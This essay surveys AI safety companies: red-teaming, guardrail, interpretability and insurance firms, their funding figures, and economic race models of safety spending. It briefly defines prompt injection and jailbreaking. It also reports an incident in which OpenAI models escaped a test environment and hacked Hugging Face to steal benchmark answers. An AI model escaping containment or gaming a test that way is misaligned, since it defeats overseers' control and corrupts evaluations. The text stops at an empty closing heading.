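# AI safety companies and the commercial pressures on them

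## What AI safety companies are and what they sell

AI safety companies are for-profit businesses whose main product or stated purpose is to make artificial intelligence systems safer. Most sell services or software. They attack models before release to see how they fail, monitor what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) do inside a customer's network, study the internal workings of models, or certify and insure finished products. A few train large models themselves and give safety as the reason they exist. The best known of these is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is also a frontier developer, one of the few companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI. The industry grew out of a small research field that depended almost entirely on charitable grants, and much of that field still does.

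### Safety, security and assurance

People in the industry use the terms AI safety, AI security and assurance loosely. Strictly, AI safety means preventing harm that comes from the system itself, such as a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose or an agent deleting a database it was asked to tidy. AI security means protecting the system from attackers, who might steal the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys them, which is called prompt injection. Assurance means giving someone else evidence about a system's safety or security. For example, a bank that wants to deploy an agent cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, so it relies on a report or certificate from someone who has.

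*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, for example a developer's report of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can involve both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then vouches for their accuracy or for the organisation's compliance with a standard. By that definition, much of what companies sell as auditing is only evaluation. According to the same paper, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

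They also sort the risks from frontier models into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Unintended behaviour is plainly a safety problem and model theft a security problem, but misuse is both. Someone who "jailbreaks" a chatbot (talks it out of its refusals) to get help with a cyberattack is attacking the chatbot, and the cyberattack then harms other people.

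This overlap is a large part of why one company often sells all three. For example, a firm that has collected ten thousand prompts that make chatbots misbehave can run them against a developer's new model and charge for the report. It can use the same prompts to build a guardrail, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever breaks a set policy. It can then watch live traffic for the same patterns. Alice (2026), a New York company, works roughly this way. Before a model comes out, its researchers simulate malicious prompts and agent tasks for developers, including Anthropic, Google and Cohere. After the release, Alice sells other businesses tools to set their own policies, rehearse attacks, and monitor inputs and outputs in real time. Both lines of work draw on a dataset of harmful content it built over nearly a decade of tracking fraud and extremism on large online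 platforms.

The loose vocabulary can mislead people reading a product page. Software that stops a chatbot from leaking customer records is useful, but it gives no evidence about whether the underlying model would deceive the people running it.

### Five kinds of organisation

Unlike other AI safety companies, safety-minded developers build the systems whose risks they set out to reduce. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models and that people worried about the danger should be among those training them. Anthropic funds this work by selling access to its models. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company promises on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people across a wide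 range of intellectual tasks. Under that plan, by contrast, it has no product to sell until it builds the superintelligence, and investors fund it until then.

Evaluators and red-teamers test other companies' models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Apollo Research, a London company that began as a non-profit, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or pursues goals it hides from them. Irregular measures how much a model would help in a cyberattack and how well it withstands one. Gray Swan runs public contests that offer prize money for breaking models. Alice also does this kind of work, at least in the half of its business that serves developers. Non-profits such as METR do similar work, so these companies can end up competing with organisations that don't need to make a profit.

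Guardrail and monitoring vendors have many more potential customers, since any firm whose staff use chatbots, or whose software contains one, could want their product. WitnessAI sells large companies a platform to monitor and control what employees and AI agents do with models. White Circle sells checks on inputs and outputs to firms that build applications on someone else's model. These vendors work with the traffic to and from the model and rarely see its internals.

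Interpretability companies study what happens inside a model. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability researchers try to find which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts or behaviours, then test each finding by changing the pattern and checking whether the behaviour changes. Goodfire sells this as a way for customers to understand, monitor and edit their models. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), by the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, lists 54 investments in AI safety companies since January 2024, and Goodfire is the only interpretability company on the list.

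Certifiers and insurers sell assurance most directly. The AI Underwriting Company maintains a standard for AI agents, has auditors test products against it, and offers insurance to the makers of products that pass. Combining testing with insurance is attractive because an insurer that will pay for a failure has a reason to want the test to be hard. Armilla AI sells assessments and warranties on a similar principle.

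The boundaries between these groups change. New Market Pitch counted about $51 million of investment in stand-alone guardrail companies in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026. It attributed the decline to the fact that monitoring and testing companies now include guardrails in their own products.

AI safety companies can also be grouped by where their products act between the model and its user, as Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes do in an essay for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also funds new AI safety projects. Model developers use interpretability and evaluation tools, application makers use content screening and red-teaming, and businesses that deploy the applications use guardrails and monitoring. Audits and insurance apply to all three from outside. Mawby and Landes compare this to a card payment, which passes through a shop terminal, a processor,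 a card network and a bank. Each of those can catch fraud, and it would be strange to rely on the bank alone.

The comparison fits misuse by customers but works less well for dangers that arise at the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without ever being released to the public, because developers use their own models internally, where a customer's guardrails would not detect the harm. They add that an audit of a company that relies on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

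### Legal forms and who pays

A non-profit has no owners, so it cannot sell shares or pay out a surplus to shareholders. Its money comes mainly from grants and donations, though it may also charge for its work. The directors of an ordinary company run it in the interest of its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. A PBC can sell shares like any other company, and its shareholders normally elect the board. Its directors can therefore make decisions that cost money for the sake of safety, but the legal form does not guarantee that they will.

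Grants pay for work that has no customer. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, which recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Redwood is a non-profit laboratory that studies how to keep control of models that might be working against their operators. It also does work that a company might charge for. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two main outside groups OpenAI turned to (Smith, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

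Mawby and Landes argue that a grant-funded research group can carry on for years by persuading a few grantmakers and fellow researchers, without learning whether anybody would use its work, whereas a company learns this quickly from its revenue. They concede that some necessary research has no buyer. This exception is large, because most of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe are in no position to pay for the research.

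A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, expects most of them to fail, and counts on a few to grow enormously. Each company gets money to spend before it has customers, and can offer shares to the engineers it wants to hire. In return, it has to aim to grow large enough to cover the fund's losses on other companies. Sales bring in money on less demanding terms than grants or venture capital, provided customers want the product that makes AI safer, but sometimes they want a related product instead.

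Few organisations fit a single category. Coefficient Giving, for example, now invests in for-profit companies as well as making grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to avoid having a financial stake in companies that its policy work might affect.

### From grants to venture capital

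For most of its history, the AI safety field was funded almost entirely by grants. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a field so small that the money went mainly to training people and starting research centres, with wide freedom over what to study. There was almost no market for safety work because hardly any businesses used the kind of model that worried the researchers.

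ChatGPT changed that, and by late 2023 people in the field were asking whether safety work could pay for itself. One of them was Eric Ho, who had left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he co-founded, because he was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. In a forum post, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, he argued that a non-profit can grow only as far as donations allow, whereas a company can raise money from investors who would never donate. He guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. He admitted that any given venture-backed company would probably fail.

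The post lists many of the products the industry went on to sell. Ho proposed red-teaming as a service, audits, test software, monitoring, and interpretability tools, and described the problems each would face. Frontier developers, he wrote, were a small market, though each could be worth a lot, and an evaluation business would have to compete with non-profits that worked for free. He expected most of what a monitoring product caught to be mundane. Ho, who went on to lead the interpretability company Goodfire, called interpretability "quite early" and expected it to need an open-source business model. His list does not include insurance, which others have since built businesses on.

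He recommended the PBC as the legal form. He thought stronger structures might be better in principle, but OpenAI's board had just dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, and he expected investors to be wary of unusual governance for some time. A reply from Apollo Research was less enthusiastic about the idea of such a company, warning that customers and investors could pull it away from its most useful work.

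Programmes to help people start AI safety organisations came next. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 that produced eleven organisations, and let founders choose between for-profit and non-profit structures. Seldon Lab runs an accelerator for start-ups that address the risks of highly capable AI. The venture firm Fifty Years, or 50Y, helps scientists and engineers become founders through a programme called 5050, which has included an AI safety track. Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have a company, created a programme named def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that endanger them. BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week brings would-be founders to San Francisco for five days and offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitches it backs. According to Manifund, the programme's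 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million in outside funding.

In September 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It is open to for-profit applicants. The call compares AI to aviation, medicine and finance, which each have their own certifiers, regulators or auditors.

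### How large the sector is

The most widely circulated figures come from Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and AI companies. In December 2025 it announced that 847 "safety tech" providers worldwide had raised $1.1 billion that year, up from $792 million in 2024. Of that $1.1 billion, more than $927 million went to a category called AI safety, security and assurance.

Safety tech is a much broader category than AI safety. Paladin's earlier definition covered technology to make "safer online experiences" and to protect users from harmful content or contact, which mostly meant tools for moderating social media. The 2025 edition, PUBLIC's *International State of Safety Tech*, widened the definition to include fraud prevention, AI safety and systems that span the digital and physical worlds. It also counts companies that check users' ages, which form its third-largest investment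 category, largely because new laws require such checks. PUBLIC, the consultancy that did the research, used investment databases and its own AI-built datasets.

The figure of 847 is therefore close to useless as a count of AI safety companies. The investment figures are more informative. If the $927 million refers to 2025 alone, as its place beside the annual total suggests, about 84 per cent of the investment went to AI, and all the age checkers, moderators and fraud detectors shared the rest. Growth is harder to judge because some of the rise since 2024 may come from the wider definition. The employment figures also suggest this. Paladin reported more than 40,000 jobs in the sector, but growth of only 2 per cent among firms that were already in the count.

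New Market Pitch used a narrower definition, counting only disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies that devote more than 80 per cent of their activity to reducing harms and failures from AI. It excluded frontier developers and general cybersecurity firms. Its total for 2025 was $626 million, about a third less than Paladin's AI category. Even this count is generous in places. About a sixth of its total since 2024 went to LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes and does not obviously reduce anyone's risk. The list also has gaps. It includes Goodfire's 2026 round as follow-on money but no earlier Goodfire round.

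Whether to include developers matters more than any of this. Safe Superintelligence alone had raised a reported $8 billion by October 2026 (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). That is more than five times the combined total of New Market Pitch's 54 rounds.

The same problem of definition affects the comparison with philanthropy. Mawby and Landes write that venture funding dwarfs philanthropy, citing some $190 billion of venture investment in AI in 2025, but that figure covers all AI. Comparing funding for safety companies with funding for safety grants gives a quite different result.

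| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in safety tech of all kinds (Paladin Capital Group) | $792m | $1.1bn | – |
| Investment in specialist AI safety companies (New Market Pitch) | $369m | $626m | $439m to May |
| Grants for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |

Coefficient Giving is one of thirteen funders that Manifund tracks. Manifund's estimates for them total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. By those estimates, specialist companies and grantees received similar amounts in 2025, but grantees have probably received much more in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and because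 many of Coefficient's commitments cover two or three years of work.

Venture funding is also more uneven than grant funding. Three deals made up 81.5 per cent of New Market Pitch's total for early 2026, so one more large round could change the comparison. The two sources are connected. Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, but the technology news site TNW notes that the next wave of donations will come from shares in AI developers, whose models the grantees examine. A fall in the value of those companies would therefore hurt both the grants and the start-ups.

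## Why a competitive market supplies too little safety

A company that makes its model safer pays for all the work but receives only part of the benefit, because many of the people who gain are neither its customers nor its investors.

### Harm to outsiders

Economists call damage to people outside a transaction an external harm. For example, when someone uses an image model to make a fake sexual picture of a classmate, the harm falls on the classmate, and the developer still collects its fee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives a similar example and adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source.

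Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and one more test would cut that chance to 4 per cent. The test prevents $60 million of expected harm (6 per cent of $1 billion) but delays the release, which costs the developer $30 million. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the test is worth running, but the developer counts only the harm it would bear itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. If it bears half of the harm, the test saves it $30 million and it breaks even. If it bears 30 per cent, the test saves it only $18 million, so it makes more money by skipping the test.

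An AI company could easily bear well under half of the harm its model causes. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used. A start-up with $200 million in assets cannot pay out more than that, so it bears at most a fifth of a $1 billion harm. Liability law and insurance can raise the share, but only for harm that somebody can trace to its source and value in money.

Whether a developer gains by testing also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million cost comes from customers who buy from a competitor during the delay, and the other $10 million is staff, computing and late revenue. If every rival has to run the same test, customers have nobody to switch to. The test then costs the developer $10 million, and it gains by testing if it bears more than a sixth of the harm, so a developer that bears 30 per cent would run the test. Even when customers do switch,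 most of the $20 million is not a loss to society because competitors earn it, so competition makes safety look more expensive to each company than it is for all of them together.

Without a common rule, competition pushes companies to test less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its competitors do the same to keep up, and they all end up with less testing and roughly the same position in the market. It presents this as a general mechanism and doesn't measure how often it happens. A company in this position could sincerely want regulation and still refuse to slow down alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita likewise concludes from the model that when AI executives call for industry-wide rules, those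 rules can serve their firms' own interest by reducing the pressure to keep pace.

Some harm does fall on the people who pay for AI, and competition can help in those cases. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that trains such errors out of its own chatbot lowers its costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

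The developer's incentives are weaker. Its safety training helps all the agencies at once, but the developer recovers only the part of that benefit it can bargain back in access fees, so it may spend too little. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, but the model helps explain why so many safety companies sell guardrails and monitoring to businesses that deploy AI. These businesses suffer directly when a chatbot fails.

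### Quality that buyers cannot see

Buyers may want safety but not pay extra for it, because they cannot tell which products are safe. *The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), shows what happens in such a market through the example of used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

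In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 1/2, so a buyer values them at 3/4 on average and won't pay 1. At a price of 3/4, the average quality falls to 3/8, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs, so nobody trades.

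Unlike a used-car seller, an AI developer chooses the quality of what it sells. If buyers pay the same for a carefully tested model as for a carelessly tested one, the careful developer has higher costs but earns no more. Buyers also learn slowly from experience, because a customer will probably go a year without a serious failure whether the yearly chance of one is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. Safety companies face the same difficulty with their own products, since a customer who cannot judge a model may be no better at judging its guardrails.

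In theory, good sellers can avoid this problem by proving their quality. If proof is free and anyone can check it, the best seller has a reason to publish, then the next best, and so on until buyers can infer that a seller who publishes nothing is the worst. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, point out that real sellers often publish their favourable results and withhold the rest. They tested how much disclosure helps in a simulated market. Participants worked through several tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. One group saw no information about the systems, a second saw each system's accuracy, and a third saw both accuracy and a score for data quality, which indicated how well the system would handle new cases.

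Knowing only a system's accuracy improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants with full information avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and lost around 20 per cent compared with delegating everything. The experiment supports simple, compulsory disclosure of ordinary performance. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would deceive the people running it.

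Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licences, and their counterparts in AI are warranties, developers' reputations and audits. All of these help buyers find what they want. A perfectly informed bank would pay more for a model that protects the bank's data, but it has much less reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital.

### The race to be first

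In both the testing example and the used-car market, companies take the size of the prize as given. If the first company to build a very powerful system gains far more than the second, each has another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model, and much of the later work builds on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

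A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Nobody wants to move when the gain equals the loss:

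s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity between them reduce safety. Safety increases with µ, which measures how much skill matters in the race, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill decides the winner.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, and its safety level equals the gap between them divided by e. A close race is then very dangerous. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

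| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make a disaster less likely, because a weak team that has skimped on safety is less likely to win.

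Parts of this describe today's market well. Only a few developers are at the frontier, testing takes time, and a catastrophe would hurt all the developers. They can also study each other's released models, although not those kept for internal use. Other parts fit badly. The teams choose their safety level once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another. Only the winner's AI can do damage, but real developers in second and third place also release models that could cause harm. The teams also have no customers who might refuse an unsafe product.

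The model's most doubtful assumption is that there is a single prize. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that AI competition has no finish line, because rivals quickly copy what a leader discovers and AI products have few of the network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) that let an early leader keep a market. If they are right, winning is worth little more than coming second, which in the model means a low e and a safer race. But companies would still hurry if they mistakenly believed the winner would take the whole market.

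### What newer models change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of commercial leadership without guaranteeing it, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, a developer accepts an extra month of delay if it reduces the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 comes from preferring money sooner, 0.5 from ignoring the two-thirds of its added hazard that falls on its rivals, and about 7.5 from the fear of losing commercial leadership.

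In this calibration, the racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. The prize therefore dominates partly because of these choices. When Gan lowers the starting risk to 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 per cent in the main case.

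Fear of a catastrophe may do little to slow a company down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough firms in the market, all of them keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which the shared catastrophe does not affect each racer's decision about when to move.

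But profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

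Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, however, information increases the danger. Both results can hold because the effect of information depends on how long the competition lasts. In a single race, a team that knows how close its rivals are is tempted to cut corners. Information also lets firms in a long contest see whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace. Today's developers are in a long contest, so outside testing of their internal models is more valuable than the 2013 model would suggest.

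The model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait for a rival's experiments to reveal the risks. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. A laboratory game with small stakes is only a rough guide to how companies behave, but the finding suggests that a developer's caution may depend on whether it is ahead.

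These models bear directly on safety-minded developers, since one company's caution may not make its competitors cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise by one firm to go slower should lead the others to slow down too. Gan is less optimistic, finding that rivals slow only part of the way and that one developer's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint imposed on all. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically makes everyone safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often has the opposite effect. An investor who backs a developer for its safety record would therefore need to know how much more safety-conscious it is than its competitors.

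### When safety pays for itself

In all of the race models, a company gives up money, time or performance to make a system safer. People in the field call this the safety tax, or alignment tax. Many founders of safety companies reply that the tax can be negative, because safety work often makes a product more valuable. Customers prefer an AI model that follows instructions reliably, which is also safer, and an agent that never deletes the wrong database is easier to sell.

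The tax is negative when the extra revenue and avoided losses exceed the full cost of the work, including the delay. If the $30 million test also wins the developer a hospital contract worth $40 million in profit, the developer ends up $10 million better off, not counting the harm to outsiders. The hospital must care about the failure that the test detects and believe the result. A negative tax is therefore most likely when the work addresses frequent, visible failures that hurt the customer, and least likely when it addresses rare failures that hurt strangers or dangers inside the developer that no customer sees.

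A company's safety work can make money overall and still leave the public with too little safety, because further work eventually stops being profitable. Suppose the first $10 million of red-teaming removes embarrassing failures and brings in $25 million. The next $10 million would uncover rarer failures, and fixing them would be worth $4 million to customers and $40 million to the public. A company that maximizes profit would stop after the first $10 million because customers wouldn't pay enough to cover the second, even though the benefit to the public would exceed the cost.

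Some people in the field doubt that the market rewards safety even this much. The essay *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* argues that the AI safety movement's only real commercial influence depended on users, regulators and investors caring about a company's focus on safety, and that they have turned out not to. That is too sweeping, because customers can ignore a developer's general reputation for safety and still pay for a specific protection they need.

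### The commercial level of safety spending

Outsiders who supply more safety work may change little if companies already fund as much as is profitable. This argument spread among safety researchers and funders in 2026. In its simple form, a developer spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it reaches that point at $100 million a year, and a charity then funds free tools that replace $10 million of the developer's own safety work. The developer still has the safety it wanted, so it cuts its safety budget to $90 million. Total safety work stays the same, and the developer has $10 million to spend on something else, possibly on faster AI development.

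Incidents can change how much safety the market supplies. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. People who argue that the market supplies too little safety believe the incident made safety and security more valuable to developers. They also worry that preventing small, visible failures may weaken the pressure on companies and governments to deal with larger ones. This second claim is much more speculative, and acting on it would mean accepting real harm now for an uncertain political benefit later.

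The basic argument is sound for safety work that a developer would otherwise have done itself, but nobody has measured how much of the work is of this kind. The argument also assumes that outside companies donate a fixed amount of work, whereas a safety company usually tries to make the work cheaper. If five developers can share a test suite that each would have had to build alone, testing becomes cheaper and each may do more of it. They may still spend some of the saving on moving faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

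Outside safety work can also add to a developer's own. An evaluator that finds an unknown flaw gives the developer's safety team more to do. A developer cannot fully replace an outside test with an internal one, because customers have less reason to believe a company's report on itself. Research that no developer would pay for, such as ways to verify an international treaty on AI, does not displace any of a developer's own work.

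## Why customers pay for AI safety

AI safety companies sell mainly to frontier developers, which want to find a model's faults before releasing it, and to ordinary businesses, which want to use AI without losing data or money. Both pay to protect themselves from losses, and there is much less evidence that they pay for anything else.

### What frontier developers buy

Developers usually pay for safety testing when they are about to release a model. Once the model is public, thousands of people will try to break it, and the developer wants a contractor to find weaknesses before the press reports them. The developer also needs results for its system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. Gray Swan (2026) counts 11 recent system cards that cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

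Developers have their own red teams, but a specialist can collect attacks on many companies' models. More than 15,000 people have taken part in Arena, Gray Swan's public contest, producing over a million records of attacks. Gray Swan uses these records to train Shade, which attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, a guardrail it sells to other businesses.

Outside tests are cheap for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). That is about 90 times Alice's annual revenue. The team preparing the model for release probably pays for the testing. Delaying the release can cost far more than the test, so the developer has little reason to haggle over the price but a strong reason to avoid tests that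 don't fit its schedule.

A bigger problem for the sellers is the small number of developers. In January 2026, Calcalist's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security* reported that Alice worked with seven of the ten largest foundation models. By August, Alice said it worked with eight of the ten leading AI labs. It therefore has to sell more to each developer or find other customers.

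Tests of slow or diffuse harm are harder to sell to developers. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing to go public that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood" (The New Republic, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). A five-year study of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier could be valuable, but it wouldn't be ready for the next release, and few customers would cancel a contract because nobody had done it.

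### What other businesses buy

Businesses usually start looking for protection when their staff begin using chatbots or when a department wants to give an AI agent access to company systems. An employee might paste customer records into a chatbot, or a prompt injection might make an agent send out confidential files. An agent can also do expensive damage without an attacker, for example by issuing thousands of unapproved refunds.

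The people responsible for information security typically make the purchase. Zenity, for example, sells software that monitors and controls AI agents. In *Zenity Raises $125 Million*, an announcement on the website of its investor Intel Capital, SoftBank's Tadashi Iida says that Zenity lets his company deploy agents with confidence. Iida is responsible for information security and risk at SoftBank, so he would have to answer for a leak.

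Security staff can also delay a project that the rest of the company wants. WitnessAI markets its product partly as a solution, promising to give security teams clarity and help the business move faster. Ashton Kutcher, whose firm led WitnessAI's latest investment round, blames slow corporate adoption of AI on "tech doubt".

Suppose an AI agent would save an insurance company $400,000 a month, but the security review will take six months. A monitoring tool that costs $300,000 a year would satisfy the reviewers in two. The company would gain four months of savings, or $1.6 million, so the tool would pay for itself even if it never blocked an attack. But a tool that reassured the reviewers without protecting anyone would be worth just as much to the project's managers, at least until something went wrong.

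A business has little reason to prevent harm that it profits from. A retailer will pay to stop its shopping assistant from inventing discounts, but it is less likely to pay to test whether the assistant pressures lonely customers into buying things they don't need, because those sales raise its revenue.

### What the sales figures show

Most public sales figures come from companies' own funding announcements. The usual measure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscription contracts.

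| Company | Latest investment | Sales information published | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $140m, August 2026 | ARR "approaching" $100m; AI business up more than 500% in two years | How much of the ARR comes from AI |
| Gray Swan | $40m, May 2026 | More than 20 customers | Revenue |
| WitnessAI | $58m, January 2026 | ARR up more than 500% in a year | ARR before or after the increase |

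Alice provides the strongest evidence, but its ARR includes its older work for online platforms such as TikTok, which it began under the name ActiveFence. The announcement is consistent with annual revenue from AI work growing over the past two years from less than $10 million to $60 million, or from less than $2 million to $12 million.

The company's valuation is also in dispute. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg the August round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) gives $800 million. Investors valued the company at more than half a billion dollars in 2021, according to Globes, so its value has less than doubled during five years of rapid growth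 in AI.

Gray Swan's customers include AI developers and other businesses. One of its investors, Jake Flomenberg, says that corporate security teams now apply the developers' standard to their own AI systems. A contract with a famous developer may therefore be worth more to Gray Swan as advertising than as revenue. Snowflake, a data-software company, builds Gray Swan's protection into its platform, but it invested in Gray Swan's funding round, so its endorsement is not independent evidence of demand.

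WitnessAI's reported growth of 500 per cent is hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could mean a rise from $1 million to $6 million or from $10 million to $60 million. The Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* repeats the figure, but its information came from the company. WitnessAI lists customers in finance, utilities, car making, airlines, retail and telecoms, which suggests demand extends well beyond technology companies.

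These figures are good evidence that businesses buy AI security and that some vendors are growing quickly. They don't separate demand for security from demand for safety in the stricter sense, so they are weak evidence of the latter.

### Stated concern and actual spending

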